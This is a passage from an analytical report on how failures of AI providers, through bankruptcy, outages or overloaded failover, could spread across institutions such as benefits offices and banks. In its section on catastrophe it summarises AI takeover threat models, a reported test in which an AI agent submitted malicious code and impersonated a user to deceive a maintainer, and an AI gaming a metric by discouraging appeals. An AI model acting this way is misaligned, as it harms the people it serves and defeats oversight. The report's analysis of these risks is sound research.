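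It is less clear whether other people in the same jobs would have acted differently. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown Amazon's research by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the report seriously enough to fix the problem or pause access. If either criticism is right, different officials or managers might have avoided the shutdown.

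The next order could also affect a second provider. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, so one decision could affect two equally powerful models from different companies. The office mainly needs a model that reads forms accurately, so it could use a less powerful backup, which would probably be safer from this kind of order. An open-weight model on the office's own machines would be harder for anyone to switch off remotely.

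### What bankruptcy does to customers

The people who run an insolvent company work mainly for its creditors. In Britain a court or the company's lenders can put administrators in charge. In the United States a company can file for Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. With the court's approval, it can reject contracts. A customer whose contract it rejects usually gets only a claim for compensation, in competition with other creditors.

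Nirvanix, an American cloud storage firm, had raised $70 million from investors, including $25 million in May 2012. On 17 September 2013 it told customers to move their data out within two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Cloud Storage Provider Nirvanix Shutting Down* (2013). It later extended the deadline to 15 October, and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 1 October. iTnews' *Enterprise cloud storage provider to shut down* reports that IBM had been selling Nirvanix's storage under its own name, so many customers may not have known they were using it. IBM replaced it with its own storage service.

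Two weeks may be too short to copy the data out. The time needed is the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection. *End-of-life in the Cloud* (DSHR's Blog, 2013) used this calculation to show that customers of Amazon's far larger storage service could never have emptied it in 13 days. The benefits office receives 2.5 million claims a year. If each takes up five megabytes, eight years of claims come to 100 terabytes, which would take a little over nine days to copy at one gigabit per second. If 50 such offices had to share a ten-gigabit connection out of the same failing company, they would need 46 days.

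In Britain, 2e2 ran data centres and other computer services for companies and several parts of the National Health Service. It went into administration on 28 January 2013, after what ChannelBiz's *Grim Outlook For 2e2 As Administrators Appointed* (2013) describes as reckless acquisitions and a lack of funding. The administrators soon ran out of cash. Computer Weekly's *2e2 datacentre administrators hold customers' data to £1m ransom* reports that on 6 February they asked customers for about £960,000 to keep the data centres open until 15 February, and gave them until 5 p.m. on 8 February to agree. The 20 largest customers were to pay £40,000 each and the smaller ones £4,000.

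Customers could not leave quickly, because the administrators thought that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks. The money would have covered little more than one week. 2e2 also leased its equipment, which complicated matters because customers' data sat on machines that belonged to someone else (The Register, 2013). Field support, business applications and several other services ended at once, according to Digital Health's *2e2 customers to stump up £1m* (2013).

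A bankrupt company may also try to sell the data it holds. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It planned to auction its platform together with chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. These figures come from California's attorney general, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information.

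The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, an effort Giella describes as bipartisan in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company had named only one bidder, which was formed the day before the company picked it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should also hold back the AI models until it knew whether the company had been entitled to the data used to build them.

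In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million at auction, subject to the court's approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company said that the service would keep running and that the buyer would receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

Character.AI's users were consumers who had accepted standard terms. The benefits office is probably in a stronger position, because a contract for processing claimants' records normally keeps the office in control of them and requires the software firm to return or delete them. The office should still check what the contract provides if the firm changes owners, since it would have no say in choosing the new one.

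### The finances of the large providers

InfoQ quotes a commentator who thought Nirvanix would have passed most customers' checks, so a supplier's success in raising money is weak evidence that it will survive. The large AI providers are much bigger than Nirvanix, and what they have published or leaked is partly reassuring. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, and its high reported gross margin means it earns far more from its existing models than it spends running them. But gross margin normally leaves out the cost of developing the next models, and Anthropic can afford its computing commitments only if its revenue keeps growing.

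Central banks have worried more about how the whole industry pays for its data centres. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it coming from outside finance, mostly debt. It warned that a fall in the value of AI companies could then cause losses for lenders. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also describes a shift from companies' own cash to borrowing. Neither publication estimates how likely any one provider is to fail, which the office would most like to know.

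AI companies' dependence on one another makes a supplier's finances harder to judge. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI provider, which agrees to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's services. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales over the following years, which may help to raise its share price, though the money was originally its own. Critics call this circular investment. It can be sensible, because the provider needs the computing power and the cloud company may profit from its stake in the provider. But the sales are weaker evidence of demand than the same sum from hospitals and banks would be.

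In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent their customers money to buy their products. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the manufacturers lost both the loans and the future sales. Amazon and Google are both shareholders in Anthropic and suppliers to it, so they are exposed in the same two ways. Unlike Lucent's weaker customers, both have large businesses outside AI, so they could probably absorb the loss, but a specialised data-centre company with one or two big tenants might not.

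An investor in an AI provider will not necessarily protect the provider's customers. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic when Amazon's report set off the events of 12 June.

### Would someone buy a failed provider?

A large provider's services could well outlive the company. If the company failed, the most likely cause would be the cost of training new models and of long contracts for computing power. Its existing models could still earn more than they cost to run, so a buyer could cut that spending and keep serving customers. Chapter 11 bankruptcy is designed to allow this. The cloud companies already host many of the models and would lose a very large customer if the service closed, so they would have reason to lend the provider money or offer to buy it.

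The earlier bankruptcies partly support this. Character.AI kept running and found a buyer within two months. DatacenterDynamics reports that even 2e2's data centres survived, because the investment firm Oakley Capital bought them and hired the telecommunications company Daisy to run them. By then several large customers, including Vodafone and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, had decided to leave. The administrators found no buyer for 2e2 as a whole, so customers of its other services got no rescue.

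A provider of foundation models would also need far more money to stay open while it looked for a buyer. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX alone about $100 million a day once all the capacity is available. 2e2's administrators had to raise less than £1 million from customers in two days, and they struggled to do so. The natural buyers of a large provider are its rivals, and competition authorities might take months to approve a sale to one of them. If Google bought Anthropic, business spending would become even more concentrated. Even after a successful rescue, the new owner could raise prices or retire models it did not want to maintain, and the office might have to run a new round of tests.

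The office is more likely to lose its software firm than its provider, and it has less reason to expect a rescue, because few buyers would compete for a small company whose main asset is a contract with a benefits office. Suppose the firm has a 3% chance of closing each year, and the office would need 60 working days to get a replacement running, even with an exit plan. The average loss is 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 working days a year. The office loses only 1.25 days a year to a service that is down 0.5% of the time, and that loss is spread over many short interruptions, whereas it would lose all 60 days at once if the software firm closed. It would then have 480,000 claims waiting when the replacement started, and with 10% spare capacity it would need 600 working days to clear them.

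## Tracing how one failure spreads to many institutions

If the software firm closes and only one benefits office was using it, the harm mostly stays in that office. If all 50 offices were using it, they stop on the same day and 400,000 automated claims a day go undecided. A threat model for a whole sector has to cover how one failure reaches many institutions, because a safeguard that blocks one route can leave another open or even widen it.

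### Common exposure, contagion and overload

In common exposure, many institutions depend on the same thing and lose it together. The 50 offices stop on the same day only because they all use the same firm, and they don't need to have any dealings with one another for this to happen.

In contagion, one institution's failure harms the next, which may then fail as well. If a benefits office pays late, its claimants fall behind with their rent, and a housing association that depends on those rents may be unable to pay its repair contractors. The housing association and the contractors could be harmed even if they use no AI themselves.

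In an overload, a supplier fails and its work moves to a backup that cannot handle it all, so the backup fails too. The classic case is the power blackout of 14 August 2003, when several transmission lines failed in Ohio and their current moved to neighbouring lines. Those lines overloaded and switched off automatically, which pushed more current onto others, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

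Two thought experiments help distinguish the routes. If the institutions stopped trading with one another, contagion would disappear but common exposure would remain. If every backup had unlimited capacity, only overload would disappear.

Definitions of systemic risk do not always cover all three. According to *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives*, the Bank for International Settlements describes it as a chain reaction in which one party's failure to honour a contract makes others default, which covers only contagion. An analyst who used this definition alone would look for links between the benefits offices, find few, and miss the supplier they share. In a policy note on AI and finance, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) use a wider list, including common exposures, interconnectedness, a lack of substitutes, and two sources of risk specific to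 finance, which are borrowing and the mismatch between short-term debts and long-term assets.

The routes can also combine. *A simulation of the insurance industry* cites the "LMX spiral" in London, in which reinsurers insured one another's losses and nearly brought down the system. It warns that failures that spread between firms may do disproportionate damage when the firms also hold similar investments.

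### Which routes the AI record supports

The best evidence is for common exposure. Examples include OpenAI's network failure of 23 July 2026, the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June and probably the joint failure of Grok and Claude on 3 September. None of these events had to spread from one customer to another.

Operators have documented overload many times inside their own systems, as in the Microsoft 365 failure of November 2026. The evidence that overload spreads between rival AI companies is much weaker and rests mainly on the timing of the 3 September failures.

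There is hardly any direct evidence of contagion between AI-dependent institutions. Anthropic's errors on 3 September spread to the coding tool Cursor, but for Cursor's customers this was the loss of a shared supplier. Failure is more likely to spread through financial links. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and predicts that stress in one area will spread more easily to others. That judgement is about lenders and investors, and it is untested because no large AI provider has yet failed.

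### What research on banks found

Economists have studied contagion mostly among banks, which lend to one another and so can pass on losses. In *Financial Contagion* (2000), Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale modelled four banks in four regions. Customers in some regions withdraw more money than usual while those elsewhere withdraw less, so each bank keeps deposits with others and draws on them when its own customers need cash. This works as long as total withdrawals don't exceed what the banks expected.

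Allen and Gale then let one region's withdrawals rise slightly above that total. Deposits between banks can move cash to where customers want it but cannot create more, so that region's bank has to sell long-term investments early and at a loss. If the banks are arranged in a ring, with each holding deposits in only one neighbour, one bank takes all of the loss that the first passes on. It may then fail and pass a loss to the next, until all four have failed. If every bank holds deposits in all the others, the other three share the loss and each may be able to absorb its part.

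This seemed to favour many links. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that the advantage depends on the size of the shock. In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten banks can each lose up to $10 million and survive. A failing bank passes any loss beyond that amount to the banks that lent to it, and outside creditors bear whatever the banks cannot absorb.

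| How the ten banks are linked | Banks that fail after one loses $60 million | Banks that fail after one loses $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each passes its losses to one neighbour, in a ring | 5 | 10 |
| Each passes its losses equally to all nine others | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside each group | 5 | 5 |

After the smaller loss, the first bank in the fully linked network absorbs $10 million and passes on $50 million. The other nine receive about $5.6 million each and survive. After the larger loss, they receive about $15.6 million each and all fail. The threshold is $100 million, the total the ten banks can absorb. Dense links spread a loss below that threshold thinly enough for the other banks to survive, but they spread a larger loss to every bank. In that case, gaps between groups of banks protect the groups that aren't linked to the first bank.

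*A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques* found a similar change of behaviour in a model of large European banks. When banks had too little capital or markets were extremely volatile, the system entered a regime the paper calls "strong contagion", in which early losses made further failures much more likely.

Nicholas Beale and colleagues studied common exposure in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). The banks in their model need not lend to each other. Suppose two banks each have $100 million to invest in two kinds of loan. In a given year, each kind has a 9% chance of losing half its value and a 1% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than $40 million.

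If two banks each buy a different kind of loan, each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two kinds of loan, its own chance of failing falls to 2.8%, because it can now survive one kind losing half its value. But the banks now hold identical investments, so if one fails, the other does too, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8%.

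Each bank has done what a prudent adviser would recommend, and a regulator who examines them one at a time would approve. But a regulator who also cares about joint failures may want banks to spread their money in different ways, even if that makes some of them less safe individually. The benefits offices would face a similar dilemma if each split its claims equally between the same two providers. If one provider stopped, no office would lose all its automated decisions, but all 50 would lose half of them on the same day.

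### Where the comparison with debt breaks down

If an AI provider used by 50 offices stops working, each office loses the whole service, and adding another customer would not reduce the loss for the others. Dense links between banks, by contrast, absorb small shocks by dividing the losses. If ten lenders equally share a $50 million loss, each loses $5 million.

Extra links to suppliers can make a service less reliable. If an office's service needs ten suppliers to work at the same time, each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent, the service works only about 99% of the time. More suppliers help only where one can take over from another.

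Banks also owe money to each other, so losses can travel in a circle, whereas AI services mostly run one way, from the chipmaker down to the caseworker. If a benefits office stops work, its provider loses a little revenue but is not otherwise endangered. Outages are therefore less likely than debts to cause long chains of contagion, although the shareholdings and contracts between providers and cloud companies do form financial circles.

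An outage is usually temporary, whereas money lost in a default may never be recovered. But work piles up during an outage, and clearing that backlog can cause most of the delay, so an analyst who models only the hours of downtime will underestimate it.

Customers who flee a troubled bank withdraw the cash it needs to survive. When customers leave a troubled AI service, the reduced load gives it room to recover, but their demand moves to its competitors. In a banking panic, a central bank can create money and lend it the same afternoon, whereas nobody can build a data centre that quickly.

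One part of the banking research applies well to failover. Failover moves computing capacity to where customers need it, much as deposits between Allen and Gale's banks move cash, but neither creates more. Failover works until the lost capacity exceeds the remaining suppliers' total spare capacity.

### Two suppliers and a crowded backup

Suppose 25 of the 50 offices use one provider and 25 use another, and each provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the other. At least one provider is down 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of the time, and both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. The effect on the offices depends on whether they can switch providers and on what happens when they do.

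| Arrangement | Half or more of the offices down | All offices down | Downtime for an average office |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failover | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Failover, ample spare capacity | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Failover, too little capacity | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

In a working year of 2,000 hours, an office with no failover loses about 20 hours. If it can fail over to a provider with ample capacity, it loses 12 minutes. If that provider collapses under the extra work, the office loses about 40 hours, twice as many as with no failover, and stoppages of all 50 offices at once become 199 times as common.

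The bottom row assumes that the surviving provider stops completely. Many services instead refuse requests above a limit, which is a much better outcome. Each provider normally handles 200,000 of the offices' claims a day. If it can handle 10% more, and 400,000 arrive because the other provider is down, it decides 220,000 and refuses 180,000. This is only slightly better than having no failover, when 200,000 claims would have waited. If the provider refuses claims at random, its 25 original customers lose 45% of their automated decisions because of the other provider's outage. If it serves those customers first, they lose none, and it decides one in ten of the claims from the other offices.

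Shared causes matter little once capacity is short. If 5% of each provider's failures also stop the other, the time when both are down rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%, which is a serious deterioration for offices with an ample backup. For offices with a crowded backup, the time when all of them are down falls a little, from 1.99% to 1.94%, because more of the failures coincide. An office that has checked that its two providers share no cloud or data centre still doesn't know whether its backup has enough capacity.

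The spare capacity needed to cover one provider's failure depends on how concentrated the market is. With two equal providers, each must keep half its capacity idle to take over the other's work, but with ten, each needs to keep only a tenth idle. By Menlo Ventures' estimate, Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model access. If spending is a fair guide to workload and all of Anthropic's customers switched at once, the other providers would have to do about 122% more work than usual. If Google failed instead, the increase would be only about 10%, because Google receives 9% of spending.

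Providers probably have far less than 122% spare capacity. In April 2026, Anthropic was restricting some of its subscribers because capacity was scarce. A provider could pause training new models and use those machines to answer customers, though not necessarily within minutes. For now, the main protection may be that many institutions have no automatic failover, so they wait out an outage instead of joining the rush. Each office that installs failover becomes safer in an ordinary outage but makes the rush a little larger. This resembles the dilemma that Beale and colleagues describe.

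### What financial authorities have concluded

Central banks and financial regulators have examined these routes more systematically than anyone else, because a failure that stops several banks at once can stop wages and bills from being paid. Their work covers shared suppliers and herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time because they use similar models or react to the same news. When they sell, falling prices spread the losses to others.

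The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario in which banks rely on outside AI models to deal with customers, and a widespread outage of one or several important models leaves many of the banks unable to make urgent payments. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that financial firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI in critical work so far, but that growing use could make them critically dependent on a few suppliers.

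The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reached similar conclusions. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) treats the concentration of essential services in a few cloud, data and model companies as the main systemic risk to financial infrastructure. He wants authorities to map these dependencies across the whole system and plan for correlated outages. He also warns against approving only a small set of AI providers, because a rule meant to make each bank safer could push them all towards the same supplier.

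The Bank of England's warnings have become more urgent. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, judged that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that posed systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*. At the same meeting, the committee said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)). By November it described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat and said that shared technologies and providers were deepening the connections across finance.

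Much of this change comes from AI models' growing ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, so it is weaker evidence about failures without an attacker than the headlines suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) likewise discusses shared infrastructure mainly as something attackers could exploit.

Yet defending against attackers can itself cause structural failures. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) warns that firms will have to repair software faster and more often, and that the repairs could cause errors and outages across connected services. The CrowdStrike crash shows how this can happen. Emergency shutdowns carry a similar danger. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members give the example of a "kill switch" that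 turns off one system and holds up payments across the financial system. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, makes the same point about a precautionary shutdown of any service that many firms share.

The Bank of England's 2025 assessment warned that widespread use of a few models or datasets could lead traders to herd, holding similar positions and selling together under stress. It also said AI could have the opposite effect, because better use of data could leave fewer traders overexposed when prices fall, and investment managers could offer each client a more individual portfolio. Adrian expects future sudden crashes to come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting to the same information at once. He reports that some AI-based funds already adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones.

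In April 2026 the Bank told members of parliament that it was running simulations to test the idea and would look for herding that could deepen a sell-off (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). Its November assessment also considered AI agents at different institutions that respond to similar information or deal with one another (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)).

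### The data behind the warnings

The warnings about suppliers rest on surveys of financial firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside companies supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms listed, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The FSB notes that the figure for models was only 18% two years earlier. These percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, so a model that drafts emails counts as much as one that approves loans. Firms rated only about 16% of the uses supplied by outside companies as highly material to their business.

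A newer international survey suggests concentration has grown, though it asked a different question. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, and the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms. The model shares add up to 168%, so many firms must use at least two of these providers. That could mean they have a backup, but it could equally mean that different departments use different models and couldn't manage with each other's.

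There is much less evidence on herding. The FSB found "little empirical evidence" that AI makes markets move together in ways that affect outcomes. It cites a paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This natural experiment suggests that enough investors rely on ChatGPT for outages to show up in market data, but it does not show that they make the same trades when it is working. Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes are a reason to take herding seriously, but they were not carried out on real markets.

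### What the authorities cannot measure

The FSB acknowledges the gaps. Its survey drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI annually, and none did so more often. Providers' market shares can change substantially within a year, so an annual survey can be out of date by the time it is read.

Authorities do not agree on what counts as AI. Firms also differ in whether they classify an outside model they have modified as the supplier's or their own. Participation in surveys is often voluntary, so they may miss the firms with the most to hide or the least time to answer. Most surveys do not cover the AI providers, which are often outside financial regulators' reach.

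No direct measure of herding is available. The FSB lists two that would help, a measure of how AI models interact and the results of stress tests, but says neither exists yet. Substitutes include counting how many firms use each popular model and looking for statistical links between AI use and price movements. Such links are hard to interpret because traders who don't use AI react to the same news. The Bank of England adds that firms use AI in many internal processes, so the effects of AI may not show up in the market data the Bank normally watches.

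Regulators also struggle to find out how critical a service is. They mostly rely on what each firm reports about itself, and the firm may not know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody in an AI supply chain understands the whole system, since developers don't know how customers will use their models and customers don't know the models' weaknesses. Bank regulators similarly can't usually see individual loans between banks, but they can estimate the pattern of lending from the totals each bank reports. *A dynamic approach* found that its results depended only weakly on the exact pattern. Few authorities collect even totals for how much essential work depends on each AI provider.

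The FSB found little sign that authorities were examining in depth whether one AI service could replace another. It suggests that they track the price and performance of competing services, the time and cost of switching, and the number of competitors. These measures would help a bank that wants to change supplier over several months, but they wouldn't show whether competitors have enough spare capacity at 11 a.m. on a weekday to take on a failed provider's customers. That capacity determines whether 50 benefits offices with failover have 12 minutes of downtime a year or 40 hours.

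## Judging when disruption becomes catastrophe

Forty hours of downtime a year would be a serious nuisance for 50 benefits offices, but their claimants would still get paid. Writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" to mean something much worse, though their thresholds vary widely. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is about human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Anyone building a threat model has to state which threshold they are using, because a failure could easily cost a billion dollars without threatening civilisation.

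### Why sceptics expect an opponent

There is a good case that accidents and commercial shocks rarely become catastrophes. Outages usually end within a day or two because the supplier wants its customers back. Institutions that have suffered one outage can buy a backup or keep more staff before the next. Above all, nothing is working to prolong an accident. Once AWS's engineers had restored the deleted addresses in October 2025, nothing was trying to delete them again, whereas an intelligent opponent would have looked for another way in.

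Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a stark version of this agent-centred view in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he sees a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. AI systems pursuing goals would then decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who objected would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year alone looks more like 10% than 1%.

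One of his examples shows what an opponent adds. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent submitted malicious code to a software project. The agent then posed as a user of the product to persuade the project's maintainer that the request was reasonable (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). None of the outages described so far involved anything like this.

Christiano's figures are one researcher's judgement and concern a different danger. Even if they are right, an accidental failure could still be very bad. But anyone who claims it could be catastrophic has to explain what keeps the damage growing after the first failure, and why people could not recover.

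### Pressure without an opponent

Competition might push a disruption towards catastrophe. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. It hardly matters who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

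Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt AI software that manages their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods for years, so nobody can show a court that the companies have done harm. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind. The ending is the same because competition to produce drives every version, so stopping one company would change little.

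A mild form of this pressure could arise at the benefits office. If its software firm refused to automate more of the work, the ministry could give the next contract to a firm that would.

The catastrophic ending is harder to accept without a misaligned AI. If each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, it is unclear why it would let them run out of water. The owners might all tell their AI to move faster because their rivals had, and fail to agree on a limit. Critch plainly has such a failure in mind, but the stories don't show the individual decisions that would lead to it. They also describe the companies' objectives as misaligned with human survival, so something in the system has acquired the wrong goals, even if no single AI is to blame.

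In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) come closest to a threat model with neither an attacker nor a misaligned AI. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would lose a practical reason to keep people prosperous. This could happen even if no AI sought power and every AI did exactly what its users asked.

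In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have less and less say. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also think that obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, citizens depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Benefits offices would then pay most of the population, so the same outage would do far more harm.

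The paper's argument is weakest at the step from lost influence to lost necessities, because it gives no estimate of how likely that step is or how long it would take. The argument also concerns AI that keeps working. For a threat model about suppliers that stop providing service, the paper's most useful idea is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers who expect to automate a task stop training people to do it, sometimes well before the AI is ready, and so lose their manual fallback early.

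### Damage that builds up between failures

Kasirzadeh argues that the effects of an outage may continue after it ends. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event it could once have survived triggers a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

The illustration is set in 2040. AI has flooded public debate with fakes, governments watch their citizens constantly, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Then blackouts hit three continents, markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. No superintelligent AI is involved, but an orchestrated cyberattack causes the blackouts, and propagandists, criminals and bioterrorists have done much of the earlier damage. A writer could replace the attack with an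 accident, but would still have to explain what else had made society so fragile.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is mixed evidence, because it disrupted nearly every country at once, as the hypothesis predicts, but most of them then recovered. Kasirzadeh leaves testing the hypothesis by computer simulation to future work.

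Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) addresses recovery and describes what might happen if developers fail to make AI try to do what people want. In the slow version, AI pursues what is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and drifts away from what people care about, such as less crime. If a benefits office rewarded its AI for keeping appeals low, the AI might write refusal letters that discourage people from appealing.

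In the fast version, society reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Some shock exposes a few automated systems to conditions that their training didn't cover. Their failures make conditions even more unusual, which causes more systems to fail. This much could happen with well-intentioned AI. In a recession, for instance, the benefits office might receive many unfamiliar claims from people whose businesses had closed, and its model could make more mistakes just when the caseworkers were busiest.

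But for Christiano, this scenario differs from a normal accident because it leaves behind powerful AI systems that seek influence and that people probably cannot remove. Without those systems, it would be a severe accident from which people might recover, and that largely supports the sceptics.

| Account | Does it need a misaligned AI? | Does it need an attacker? | Why people could not recover |
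|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow version | Yes | No | Human reasoning can no longer compete |
| Christiano, fast version | Yes | No, though an attack could start it | Influence-seeking AI remains |
| Critch | Probably, at the level of companies | No | People depend on the companies for basic needs |
| Kasirzadeh | No | Yes, as written | Weakened systems fail together |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | Institutions no longer need people |

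In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and the outcome depends on that. Jedlička doesn't assume that resistance would make things safe, either. People act on what they expect, as in a bank run, so fear of AI could itself cause upheaval.

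Adaptation also costs money. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine AI's effects, but they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. If they are right, sceptics cannot assume that institutions will adapt in time.

### When a delay becomes a missed payment

The benefits office can calculate its recovery time. Earlier examples gave it spare capacity for 800 automated claims a day. Suppose it has since negotiated a higher usage limit and can process 10,000 claims a day, 2,000 more than normally arrive. A three-day outage then leaves 24,000 claims waiting, which take 24,000 ÷ 2,000 = 12 working days to clear. A 30-day outage leaves 240,000 claims, which take 120 working days.

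So far the harm seems to grow in proportion to the outage, but it looks very different once there is a deadline. Suppose the office always takes the oldest claim first and has to decide each one within ten working days, because most claimants' savings run out after that.

| Length of outage, working days | Claims waiting when the AI returns | Working days to clear them | Claims decided late |
|---|---|---|---|
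| 3 | 24,000 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 80,000 | 40 | 0 |
| 11 | 88,000 | 44 | 40,000 |
| 30 | 240,000 | 120 | 800,000 |

No claims are late if the outage lasts ten days or less, but each further day makes another 40,000 late. A 30-day outage therefore makes 800,000 claims late, most of them from people who apply after the AI is working again. The office clears its backlog so slowly that someone who applies 70 working days after the repair still waits the full ten days. An analyst who estimated the harm of a 30-day outage by multiplying that of a three-day outage by ten would wrongly predict no late claims.

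Some deadlines are much shorter. A hospital may have minutes to read a scan, and a bank may have until the end of the day to send wages. It is therefore more useful to compare the length of an outage with how long people can wait. A one-hour outage can be worse for the hospital than a week-long one is for the benefits office.

Another crisis at the same time would reduce the office's spare capacity. If claims rose by 20% just after a three-day outage, the office could clear only 400 of the waiting claims a day and would need 60 working days to catch up instead of 12. If they rose by 25%, it would never catch up. Much larger rises have happened, as when new US unemployment claims went from under 300,000 a week in early March 2020 to around six million a week by the start of April.

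Such a coincidence could have a single cause. A collapse in the value of AI companies could bankrupt the office's provider and cause a recession, so that claims rose just as the office lost the means to decide them. Christiano likewise expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then.

The number of institutions affected changes both the scale of the harm and the likely response. If all 50 offices stopped for 30 days, 40 million claims would be late and no office could lend staff to another. But a government would probably act on a failure of that size, while it might leave a single office to cope. If the banks were still working, the government could pay every waiting claimant a flat sum and check later who was entitled to it. It would pay some people by mistake, but fewer people would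 go hungry.

### How much skill people lose

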